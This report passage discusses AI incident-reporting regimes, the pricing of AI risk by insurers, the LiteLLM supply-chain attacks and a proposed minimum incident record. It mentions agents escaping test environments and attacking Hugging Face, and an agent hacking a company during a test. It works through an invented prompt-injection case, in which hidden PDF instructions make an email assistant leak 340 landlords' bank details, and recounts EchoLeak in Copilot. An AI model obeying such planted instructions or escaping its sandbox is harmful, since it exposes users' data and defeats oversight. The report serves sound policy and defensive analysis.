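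How low to set the reporting threshold is a separate problem. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write down, before releasing a model, their reasons for believing that it doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakens one of those reasons would then be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. If one reason was that the developer's agents couldn't leave their test environment, a single escape would count, even if it hurt no one. But a developer could avoid reporting by giving vague reasons.

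A low threshold could also overwhelm the authority. If developers reported 20,000 near-misses a year and an official spent two hours on each, that would be 40,000 hours of work, enough for about 22 full-time staff. Sidhu and colleagues note the counter-argument that small incidents can add up to a serious problem that nobody would see in a single report. Periodic summaries would solve much of this. A developer could report dangerous events immediately and the rest every three months, grouped by type. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for many events because it lets engineers contain the problem first.

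Even a well-designed reporting mandate for frontier developers would miss many incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and AI agents also urgently need independent incident reporting. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of an open model has no record of how other people use it on their own computers, so there may be nobody able to report an incident.

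Existing regulators could cover some of these cases. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, recommend adding AI incidents to industry-specific rules, with Indian telecoms as an example. They point out that the EU's threshold of "serious and irreversible disruption" would miss an AI system that gradually degraded a phone network. A telecoms regulator already knows the operators and how their networks should perform. But if each industry's regulator writes its own form, somebody has to reconcile the forms before pooling the data.

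### Combining the two

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Dixon and Frase wrote it for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) after studying reporting systems in other fields.

If a bank's AI agent sent payments to the wrong accounts, the bank would have to report the loss. One of its engineers could voluntarily report that the agent had nearly made the same mistake a month earlier, and a customer could report a missing payment that the bank hadn't linked to AI. Each report would add information the others lacked. CSET also recommends automated collection of technical data and an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase later argued that reporting should be mandatory for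 all incidents and near-misses, whatever their severity.

GovAI's brief, published two months after the Hugging Face attack, focuses on frontier developers and would extend mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, and probably the unauthorised messages that preceded it, without anyone having to prove deception. GovAI would also specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to its operator. Philadelphia's police might then have learned where the false tip came from without waiting for Anthropic.

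For serious enough cases, GovAI recommends independent investigations, followed by checks that the developer has fixed the problem and shared the lessons. Finding suitable investigators could be difficult. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations instead of established incident-response firms. But an ordinary forensic firm may know little about why an agent behaves as it does, so an investigation would probably need expertise in both forensics and AI behaviour.

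A harder objection to answer is that a report may reveal a trade secret or describe a weakness that other attackers could use. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that keeping the information inside a state agency with limited authority imposes most of the burden of reporting and brings little of the benefit. A reasonable compromise would be to give other agencies and affected companies the details quickly, and to publish an anonymised account once the owners have fixed the weakness.

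The objection most likely to determine how candid reports are is that plaintiffs could use them in court, and Hoefer adds that regulators and prosecutors could too. Under the European Commission's template, a developer's report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That protection is modest, since a claimant could still try to use the facts in the report.

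GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) similarly proposes giving companies that disclose near-misses liability protection or good-faith credit with regulators. Critics can fairly reply that a company shouldn't escape responsibility for reckless testing by reporting it first, and that victims may need the evidence.

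One possible answer is already in CIRCIA, which bars litigants from using a company's report to CISA, or documents created solely to prepare it, as evidence. It doesn't protect the company's other records. If an AI law did the same, Hugging Face could still demand OpenAI's logs and emails in a lawsuit but couldn't use OpenAI's government report as evidence. Engineers could then describe their mistakes in the report without it being used against their company in court. Like the aviation system, the law could withhold this protection from deliberate violations and late reports. The protection would probably work best for near-misses, because there is usually no victim who could lose a claim.

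## Can insurers price AI risk with the data that exist?

Insurers hear about some incidents that never reach a regulator or a journalist, because a customer who wants a payout has to describe the loss. But insurers can identify too few claims as AI-related to set prices from those claims alone. They can still sell AI cover by using their experience of ordinary fraud and hacking, and by capping what they pay. The hardest risk to price is a failure in one widely used AI product that affects thousands of customers at once.

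### Building a premium

A premium has to cover an insurer's expected losses, expenses and cost of capital, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *P&C Insurance Industry Qualitative Report*. The expected loss is how often claims occur (frequency) multiplied by how large each one is (severity). The cost of capital is what investors charge for keeping money available in case losses are much worse than expected, so it acts as a margin for uncertainty.

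Suppose an insurer covers 4,000 small businesses against losses caused by their AI assistants. In the first year, 60 of them (1.5%) make a claim, and the average claim is $100,000.

| Part of the premium | Calculation | Amount per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.5% × $100,000 | $1,500 |
| Expenses | Sales, paperwork and claims handling | $600 |
| Margin for uncertainty | Return on the capital held in reserve | $400 |
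| Premium | | $2,500 |

If the true frequency is 2%, the expected loss is $2,000. The extra half a percentage point uses up the margin, and the insurer loses $100 per customer on average.

### Public reports, private claims and models

Public breach reports can help an insurer spot trends, imagine scenarios and write questions for applicants. If a report shows attackers breaking in through unpatched software, the insurer can ask how quickly an applicant installs updates. But the DBIR and IBM's study don't measure how likely a breach is, so the insurer has to get a figure like the 1.5% in the example from its own records. Those records also show what lawyers and forensic firms charged.

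An insurer's own records are less useful for rare disasters, so insurers also buy models of these disasters. CyberCube, a company that sells such models, builds each event in its cyber catalogue from four components: an attacker, a technique, a shared technology that many companies depend on, and the resulting harm. An insurer can use such a model to estimate how much a failure at a big cloud provider would cost it across all its policies.

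Two large insurers, Allianz and AXA XL, cite public surveys and incident counts in their recent reports on AI to describe trends, but this doesn't show that a published report has ever affected a price. Changes in policy terms are easier to see. Hinton (2026), in *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill*, reports that some insurers, including QBE, have set lower coverage limits for "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account at the victim's expense. Hinton was writing the day after the security-ratings firm Bitsight described a criminal hacking tool that works this way. The caps already existed, so Bitsight's report can't have prompted them, though earlier research on the practice may have. A cap also limits the payout without necessarily changing the premium.

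### How many claims are enough?

Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, use a credibility rule to decide how much to rely on an insurer's own claims data. A common standard requires enough claims to give the estimated claim frequency a 90% probability of being within 5% of the true frequency.

If claims occur independently, the number in a year varies around its average *n* with a standard deviation of about √*n*, so the relative error is about 1/√*n*. In a bell curve, 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The insurer therefore needs 1.645/√*n* to be no more than 0.05, which gives

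*n* = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

An insurer with fewer than 1,082 claims gives its own experience a weight of √(*n*/1,082), where *n* is its number of claims. With 60 claims, the weight is 0.24. The other 0.76 goes to an estimate from another source, such as a related type of insurance or an expert's judgement.

That other estimate can determine the price. If it is 1%, based on ordinary cyber insurance, the combined figure for the 4,000 businesses is 1.12% (0.24 × 1.5% + 0.76 × 1%), and the expected loss is $1,120 per customer. If an expert thinks AI assistants are riskier and estimates 2%, the combined figure is 1.88% and the expected loss is $1,880. The $760 difference comes entirely from the choice of estimate and is almost twice the insurer's margin.

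Even large insurers have few claims to work with once they separate AI claims from the rest. An insurer with 100,000 customers and a claims rate of 1.54%, the rate Coalition reported for 2025, would receive about 1,540 cyber claims a year. That is enough to estimate the overall frequency of cyber claims, but if AI caused 4% of them, only about 60 would be AI claims.

Estimating the average cost takes many more claims, because a few huge losses can make up most of the total. To estimate total losses to the same standard, an actuary multiplies 1,082 by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their mean. If claim sizes follow a log-normal distribution with a σ of 2, this factor is about 55, so the insurer needs roughly 59,000 claims.

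### Old claims and invisible customers

An insurer that received 60 AI claims a year would need about 18 years to collect 1,082. By then, its customers would have replaced the AI products behind the early claims many times. The credibility rule counts old and new claims equally, and an actuary can't use it to judge whether either kind is relevant to the system a customer will install next month. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that agents' capabilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability, making incidents more severe. If so, prices based on past claims would be too low.

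The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses a very wide range of losses to show how uncertain the severity of AI losses is. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) lists C$812 for Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information; $25 million for the engineering firm Arup, which paid fraudsters after a deepfake video call; and $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement with writers. CSIS attributes all of these to AI confidently generating false content, but Arup's loss was a deliberate fraud, and the writers sued over pirated books used to train Claude. An insurer would probably handle the three losses under different policies, so the range exaggerates how hard it is to price any one of them.

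A more basic difficulty is that insurers often don't know how their customers use AI. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report for CyberCube by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, explains that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not easily what for. A company that uses it to polish press releases has a very different risk from one that lets it approve refunds. Insurers can ask on an application form, but the answer may be wrong or incomplete, and will soon be out of date. Laux and colleagues expect that insurers will need to observe the company more often, from the inside and with its consent.

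The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market in mid-2025, according to CSIS. It described their answers as "informed by views and opinions rather than data in most cases", and found that insurers collected little information about AI use when they sold a policy.

An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones can lose money even if it prices their average risk correctly. Suppose half of its applicants use AI carefully and have an expected loss of $1,000 a year, while the other half have an expected loss of $3,000. The insurer charges everyone $2,000 plus expenses. Many careful companies decide that this is too expensive and leave. If only the careless ones remain, the insurer loses an average of $1,000 a year on each, a problem economists call adverse selection.

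Evidence may also be missing after a loss. AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM warn that companies without records of prompts, responses and the tools an agent used will struggle to investigate AI incidents, according to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026). Without those records, a claims handler may know that a payment went to the wrong account but not whether a criminal, an employee or the agent sent it. The insurer might then pay the claim without learning anything that would help it price future policies.

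### When one failure hits many customers

Insurance works best when policyholders' losses are independent, so that premiums from the many who have no loss pay the claims of the few who do. Accumulation, in which one cause leads to losses for many policyholders at the same time, undermines this.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in a hundred. Now suppose that all 1,000 customers depend on the same AI model, which has a 1% annual chance of a failure that costs each of them $1 million. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails. It also has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim (0.99¹⁰), so its own records would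 probably make the risk look negligible.

According to CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The provider may not have to cover much of the cost. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. A company that pays $60,000 a year and suffers a $5 million loss might recover no more than $60,000 from OpenAI, and the company's insurer could have just as much trouble recovering what it paid on the claim.

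Accumulation doesn't require a technical failure. A study by the research organisation RAND lists "legal shock" among five ways it can happen, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). For example, if a court ruled that a common way of screening job applicants with AI was illegal, thousands of employers could face lawsuits over past hiring decisions.

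### The LiteLLM attacks and the breach at Mercor

Two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 show how a single AI component can expose many companies. LiteLLM is free software that lets an application switch between AI models from different providers. It often has access to the secret keys the application uses to reach those models, according to researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at around 97 million a month.

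According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the first attack began on 19 March, when a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's automated build system installed the compromised scanner, which gave the attackers access. On 24 March they published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from the computers that ran them.

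The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only 40 minutes. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK estimates the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build systems. CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure and says they need independent verification.

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, was the first organisation to confirm it was a victim, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, video interviews and images of passports. The blog post *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist* (2026) adds that Mercor's customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and that people had filed class actions against it. One stolen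 credential could therefore lead to bills for investigators, lawyers and compensation, as well as disputes with major customers.

The second attack came in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that LiteLLM's staff had committed to a public repository in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company removed the file but didn't cancel the key. Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could reach. An insurer that covers LLMjacking could therefore receive many claims from this one attack.

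Insurers would have found it hard to price these attacks in advance. They would have needed to know which customers used LiteLLM, and some customers may not have known they used it, because LiteLLM can be a component of other software. Insurers would also have had to estimate how many exposed companies would suffer a loss. With claims averaging $2 million, they would pay $50 million if 1% of CloudSEK's 2,500 organisations made claims and $1 billion if 20% did.

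The frequency of such attacks is just as uncertain. If they occur at random, two attacks in a year are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about one every four years to seven a year (95% confidence). But the attacks may not be random, because the same weakness can cause several of them, as with the key that LiteLLM failed to cancel.

### Cover it, exclude it or stay silent

RAND published the study *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, in September 2026. They read the policy wordings that insurers file with American state regulators, along with lawsuit records and incident databases. Hinton describes the three groups of insurers they found.

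The first group *excludes* AI losses. Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wordings, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 for injury, property damage and some other harms caused by generative AI. More than 80% of American property and casualty policies use ISO's forms, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. The insurer W.R. Berkley went much further with a filing, quoted by CSIS, that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. With this wording, an insurer might try to deny coverage for a lawsuit over a breach like Mercor's because the breach involved AI software, even though the thieves used stolen credentials.

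The second group covers some AI losses explicitly. Munich Re insures companies against AI that performs worse than promised. Coalition covers certain security failures involving AI and payments prompted by deepfakes, and AXA XL covers the poisoning of training data for companies that build their own AI applications. Several start-ups sell policies only for AI. According to CSIS, the limits on these specialist products reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

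Insurers in the third group, which RAND believes is the largest, don't mention AI in their policies. This is called silent cover. A customer may reasonably expect an ordinary policy to pay for an AI loss that otherwise meets its terms, but might have to argue about wording written before anyone had considered such losses. The insurer may also be carrying a risk that it never included in the premium. RAND identified this group by elimination, and the filings it studied cover only state-regulated policies, where nobody had yet filed a standalone AI policy. The study therefore can't show how much of the whole market has silent cover.

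CSIS sees the exclusions as a broad retreat from covering AI. It cites a report by the news site The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. But insurers that receive approval don't necessarily exclude it. AIG, for example, obtained the option and said it had no current plans to use it.

CSIS also reproduces an analysis of 14 AI risks across eight types of policy, which marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A similar table for ordinary risks would also show mostly exclusions, since fire insurance, for example, doesn't cover employment discrimination. The number of exclusions matters less to a customer than whether each risk has at least one policy that covers it.

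*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that wide AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers have their own reasons to oppose these exclusions, which leave them with less to sell, but the warning is reasonable. If an AI-written email persuades a clerk to pay a fake invoice, an AI exclusion could remove cover for a fraud that the policy would have paid for if a human had written the email.

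### AI claims under other labels

Businesses ranked AI second in Allianz's 2026 survey of their biggest risks, up from tenth the year before. But AI wouldn't be among the top 20 causes of loss in commercial insurers' claims data, according to Allianz's November announcement (*Allianz*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Allianz says this is because insurers often record AI losses as cyber, product liability or crime claims. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI claims and that Allianz is building a system to label them by cause.

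Allianz sorts AI losses into four types:

- *Direct*: an AI system causes the harm, for example by giving bad advice.
- *AI-related*: the loss comes from a wider legal or business problem involving AI, such as a company exaggerating what its AI can do.
- *AI-accelerated*: criminals use AI to carry out or expand an attack.
- *AI-dependency*: something else goes wrong, and the company's reliance on AI makes the damage worse.

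In one case, a cyber-related outage hit a large retailer that used AI to forecast demand and run its warehouses. Staff had to go back to paper, picked the wrong products and lost track of stock. A claims handler could reasonably call this a cyber loss, but Allianz thinks the retailer's dependence on AI contributed more to it than the outage did.

Allianz calls the confirmed losses the tip of the iceberg, but it can't say how large the unconfirmed losses are. The survey measures what businesses worry about, not their losses. Mislabeling AI losses doesn't necessarily make today's premiums wrong. If an insurer paid for a deepfake fraud as an ordinary crime claim, the loss is already part of its claims experience for crime insurance. The label matters when AI losses are growing faster than other losses, or when an insurer wants to exclude AI risks or cover them separately.

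CyberCube groups possible losses by what goes wrong:

| CyberCube's event family | Example |
|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | A developer trains a model on pirated books |
| Output generation failure | A consultant's report contains invented sources |
| Automated decision failure | An agent hacks another company during a test |
| AI physical perils | A robotaxi drags a pedestrian |
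| Adversarial exploitation | A deepfake video call leads to a fraudulent payment |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | Criminals compromise a component that many AI products use |

CyberCube sets these six families against 11 types of policy in a blank grid, where each insurer can mark the combinations it covers (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). The grid is a useful checklist for finding silent cover. In the report's subtitle, CyberCube promises a framework for "quantifying" risk, but the report gives no frequency or expected cost for any family.

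AXA XL and S-RM also stop short of saying which policy should pay in their four scenarios. The table gives one plausible reading.

| AXA XL's scenario | Allianz's type | CyberCube's family | Policies that might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake payment fraud | AI-accelerated | Adversarial exploitation | Crime or cyber |
| AI-related data breach | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | Cyber, perhaps professional liability |
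| Defective output that harms a third party | Direct | Output or decision failure | Professional or product liability |
| Outage at a critical AI provider | AI-dependency | Supply chain failure | Cyber or business interruption |

Data breaches are the hardest incidents to classify because they can result from an attack on the AI, a mistake by an AI agent or an employee's use of an unapproved chatbot. An insurer that recorded only "AI-related data breach" couldn't later tell these causes apart, although each would call for a different price and a different question on the application form.

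Incident databases and court records can't make up for the missing claims data. In the databases RAND examined, 84% of 713 generative AI incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes, but 60% of 249 lawsuits concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. An insurer that used the incidents to predict lawsuits would therefore misjudge which kinds to expect.

### Will insurers produce the missing data?

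Optimists expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also started with very little explicit cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. As more companies buy AI cover, insurers will receive more claims and can adjust their prices.

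GovAI is more cautious, and thinks policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 only if the industry coordinates, including on collecting incident data. One precedent it cites is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists study malpractice claims from insurers' files to find out what harms patients.

Under the credibility rule, if 18 insurers with 60 AI claims each pooled their records, their 1,080 claims would be almost enough to rely on completely. But they would have to define an AI claim the same way. The largest insurer in a pool would also gain the least, while giving smaller rivals information from claims it had paid.

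Cyber insurers have shared only a little data. NetDiligence's collection contains 10,402 claims from five years, or about 2,100 a year. At Coalition's claim rate, a single insurer with 100,000 customers would receive about 1,540 a year, so the collection is only about a third larger. Notification laws, rather than insurers, produced the more complete public lists of breaches.

CSIS says cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. Insurers' questionnaires did become a common security checklist, so they probably improved some companies' defences. But CSIS doubts that insurers will generate the missing AI data by themselves, and wants the federal government to build an incident database.

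The growth of cyber insurance is good evidence that insurers can sell cover before they have good data. It is weaker evidence that they price catastrophes correctly, because they haven't yet faced the worst ones. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. CyberCube estimated the losses at up to $1.5 billion, less than a tenth of the American cyber market's $16.6 billion. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up with a commercial interest in AI insurance, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. That would be six times the size of the American cyber market. The estimate is speculative, but insurers could not show that it is too high using data on small claims, however many they collected.

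The quality of future data on ordinary losses depends partly on which policies insurers sell now. An insurer that excludes AI losses will receive few claims to learn from, and may be no better at pricing them in five years. One that covers them up to $100,000 would learn how often they happen at a limited cost. To learn how large they are as well, it would have to record each customer's full loss, including the part the policy didn't pay.

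## What would an annual report on AI incidents need to collect?

Developers, victims, insurers and regulators each hold part of the evidence about AI incidents, but no common record combines it. The contents of such a record should depend on the decisions it has to support.

| Reader | Decision | Figure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Board of a company that uses AI | Whether to give an assistant more access | Incident rates with and without that access |
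| Security team | Which safeguards to install first | How often each safeguard worked or failed |
| Insurer | What to charge and how much to cover | Frequency, cost and shared components |
| Regulator | Whether to tighten the rules | Rate of serious incidents and time to detection |
| Developer | Whether a new version is safer | Incidents per run, by version |

A board deciding whether to let its AI assistant send emails without approval needs to know how often companies that allow this have leaks, compared with companies that don't. A worldwide total of AI incidents would help little. To allow that comparison, contributors would have to record what each assistant could do and include the assistants that had no incidents.

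### The minimum record

Every extra question takes contributors time and gives them another reason not to take part. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents*, propose 30 items for each attack on an AI system, based partly on conversations with twelve industry experts. They call the list ideal rather than minimal, and accept that some people will find it a burden. A shorter record could still support the decisions in the table:

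- *System*: the product, the model underneath it, and the exact version of each.
- *Organisations*: who built the system and who deployed it.
- *Role and setting*: whether the AI was the target, the tool or the source, and whether it was in a test or in live use.
- *Access*: the data it could read, the tools it could use, and what it could do without approval.
- *Cause*: what went wrong, with the steps in order.
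- *Safeguards*: which ones were present, and which of those failed.
- *Dates*: when the incident occurred, when somebody detected it, and when somebody reported it.
- *Harm*: who suffered it, and how.
- *Cost*: how much money was lost, and on what.
- *Confidence*: whether each entry is known, estimated or unknown.

The record should contain facts about the harm, such as "340 people's bank details were exposed", instead of a grade such as "moderate". NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set up severity scoring for control incidents, but list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, one company may grade an incident "moderate" when another would grade it "severe".

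The confidence labels come from a reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues, who use them for dates and amounts. The template also lets a contributor send an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under one identification number. This would have helped with Anthropic's break-ins, which the company described in July 2026 and had to describe differently in September.

### A filled-in example

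In an invented case, a rental agency with 60 employees uses an AI assistant to answer tenants' emails. A fraudster posing as a tenant sends a repair request with a PDF attached. The PDF contains hidden instructions to look up landlords' bank details and include them in the reply, and the assistant follows them. Sixteen days later, a landlord calls the agency about a suspicious payment.

| Field | Entry | Confidence |
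|---|---|---|
| Report | Final, replacing the initial report | Known |
| System | Email assistant, version 4.2, running on a commercial language model (exact release listed) | Known |
| Built by | A software supplier, using another company's model | Known |
| Deployed by | Rental agency, 60 employees | Known |
| AI's role | Target | Known |
| Setting | Live use | Known |
| Access | Could read all emails and landlord files; could send replies without approval | Known |
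| Cause | Hidden instructions in a PDF | Known |
| Why the assistant obeyed | It probably treated the text as a request from staff | Estimated |
| Sequence | Email arrives; assistant reads PDF; searches files; sends bank details | Known |
| Safeguard that failed | Filter checked the email but not the attachment | Known |
| Safeguard switched off | Rule that holds outgoing messages containing bank details | Known |
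| Safeguard that worked | Log of the assistant's actions | Known |
| Occurred | 3 March 2027 | Known |
| Detected | 19 March 2027 | Known |
| Reported | 24 March 2027 | Known |
| Harm: disclosure | Bank details of 340 landlords | Known |
| Harm: fraud | One landlord lost $22,000, probably because of the leak | Estimated |
| Cost to the agency | $85,000 for investigators, lawyers and letters | Known |
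| Lost business | Blank | Unknown |

The cause takes two rows because investigators can often find the malicious text without learning why the assistant obeyed it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information didn't show whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or had recognised the difference and complied anyway. Investigators would need the assistant's logs, its written reasoning and details of its defences to find out.

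Most of that material is too sensitive for a shared database. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact versions, tool descriptions and redacted logs, while developers and deployers keep the full logs for investigators. Timing matters because companies delete logs. In 2025, Anthropic's default was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. With a 30-day limit, the rental agency's logs would still exist after 16 days, but they would be gone if the landlord had called after six weeks. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases.

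### Where VERIS needs changing

Verizon's VERIS vocabulary can already describe most of the rental agency's case. The actor is an outsider who wants money, the assets include a mail server, and the harm is a loss of confidentiality.

The action is harder to code. A coder might call prompt injection *hacking*, since the attacker got data out of a system without authorisation, or *social*, since the attacker used a deceptive message. Hacking fits better because the social category is about deceiving people. Whichever category Verizon chose, it would need to publish the rule with an example, so that a change in how coders apply it isn't mistaken for a change in criminals' methods.

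To record control incidents, the report would need a new field for the kind of actor: a person, an AI following instructions, or an AI acting uninstructed. It would be better to add this field alongside the existing categories of outsider, insider and partner than to make "AI agent" a fourth category, which would lose information. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents were outsiders to Hugging Face and insiders to OpenAI. Keeping the existing categories would also keep old and new records comparable. The usual motive field would make little sense for an AI acting uninstructed, so the coder could instead record the task its operator had given it.

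VERIS also doesn't record the order of events, which affects the remedy. If an agent finds a password and uses it to leave its test environment, better password storage might have stopped the escape, but if it escapes first and finds the password outside, the environment itself failed. Verizon may add sequencing in version 2.0. It wants changes to cause users as little trouble as possible and has kept an older version available for those who don't want to upgrade, so an optional set of AI fields would suit its policy.

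### What the existing templates lack

Several groups have written templates for AI incident reports. One that is ready to use is the *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container*, which the European standards body ETSI published in March 2026. It has 30 fields, based on 29 criteria from the OECD, but only eight of the fields are compulsory. Contributors must supply a title, a description and the type of harm, among other things, but can leave out the AI system's name, its developer and the date. The template has no fields for the date of detection, the system's permissions or its safeguards.

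ETSI also seems to have made some copying errors, which are easy to fix. Its severity scale lists "incident" twice and omits "disaster", the OECD's highest grade. Its list of AI tasks omits "content generation", so someone reporting a deepfake would have to type it in. ETSI's series has a separate part for security incidents, which would be the natural place to record permissions and safeguards.

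The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is turning the same OECD criteria into a global standard, ISO/IEC 25870. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a presentation by the project's editor, Garris, describes a working draft with 36 data elements that covers near-misses as well as harm. As of May 2026, the draft had four stages left, and publication was planned for October 2027. If ISO meets that date, 2028 will be the first full year in which contributors can record incidents under the finished standard. The standard won't settle who should run a reporting system, who must report, or when.

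The two most detailed templates have complementary strengths. Bieringer and colleagues' template records the safeguards in place, whether the attacker got round them, and where the model's data and code came from. It covers neither attackers' use of AI nor AI agents. Three of the researchers tested a draft on known incidents and mostly agreed on the labels, but they disagreed about the type of harm and whether other systems were at risk. Contributors would therefore need written guidance as well as a form. Sidhu and colleagues' template requires the model's name and version, and records separately when an incident started, was detected and ended. It can also cover several AI systems in one incident.

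| Information | ETSI | Bieringer and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI as target, tool or source | No | Target only | No | No |
| Permissions and tools | Level of autonomy only | Who could access the model | Yes | In part |
| Safeguards | No | Yes | In part | In part |
| Date of detection | No | No | No | Yes |
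| Financial cost | Optional | No amount | No | Optional |
| Confidence labels | No | No | No | For dates and amounts |
| Exposure | Breadth of deployment only | No | No | No |

A better reporting form wouldn't help a contributor that had kept no evidence. After its May 2026 workshop, NIST listed monitoring, evidence collection and new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents among the areas for future work. Carnegie Mellon University's slides from the workshop, *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), explain that AI failures depend closely on the setting, the data and the model's components, and that retraining or a data update can introduce a fault. A report therefore needs more than the model's name to identify what failed.

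NIST could also accidentally make the problem worse. Raunak and Cihon describe plans for two workstreams, one on attacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunction. If each produced its own form, an incident in which an agent escaped from a test and hacked another company might have to be reported on both. A core record shared by the two workstreams would avoid this duplication.

### Choosing a denominator

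Contributors would have to report exposure data separately, because most exposure comes from systems that had no incident and so wouldn't appear on an incident form. The right measure of exposure depends on the question being asked.

| Denominator | Question it suits | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | How likely is a company like ours to have an incident? | Deployers, suppliers, insurers | An idle assistant counts as much as a busy one |
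| Users | How many customers might an incident affect? | Deployers, developers | Some people use AI far more than others |
| Runs | Is the new version safer than the old one? | Developers, testers | A run can last minutes or days |
| Agent hours | Are agents becoming more reliable as people use them more? | Developers, cloud companies | A faster agent does more in an hour |
| Outside emails and files read | How often does prompt injection succeed? | Deployers | Many companies may not count them |

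For example, the same group of contributors might report these invented figures for two years:

| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Control incidents | 40 | 120 |
| Agent hours | 2 million | 12 million |
| Incidents per million agent hours | 20 | 10 |
| Companies using agents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 companies | 40 | 60 |

If incidents triple while agent hours grow sixfold and the number of companies using agents doubles, the rate per agent hour halves but the rate per company rises by half. A developer could fairly say that its agents had become more reliable, and an insurer that charges by the company could fairly raise its prices.

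To check whether chance could explain the halving, a statistician can multiply and divide the ratio of the two rates by

e^(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

where *a* and *b* are the two counts. With 40 and 120 incidents, this factor is about 1.43, so the second rate is probably between 35% and 72% of the first. This assumes that the incidents are independent. If one faulty update caused 60 of the 120, the true uncertainty would be much larger.

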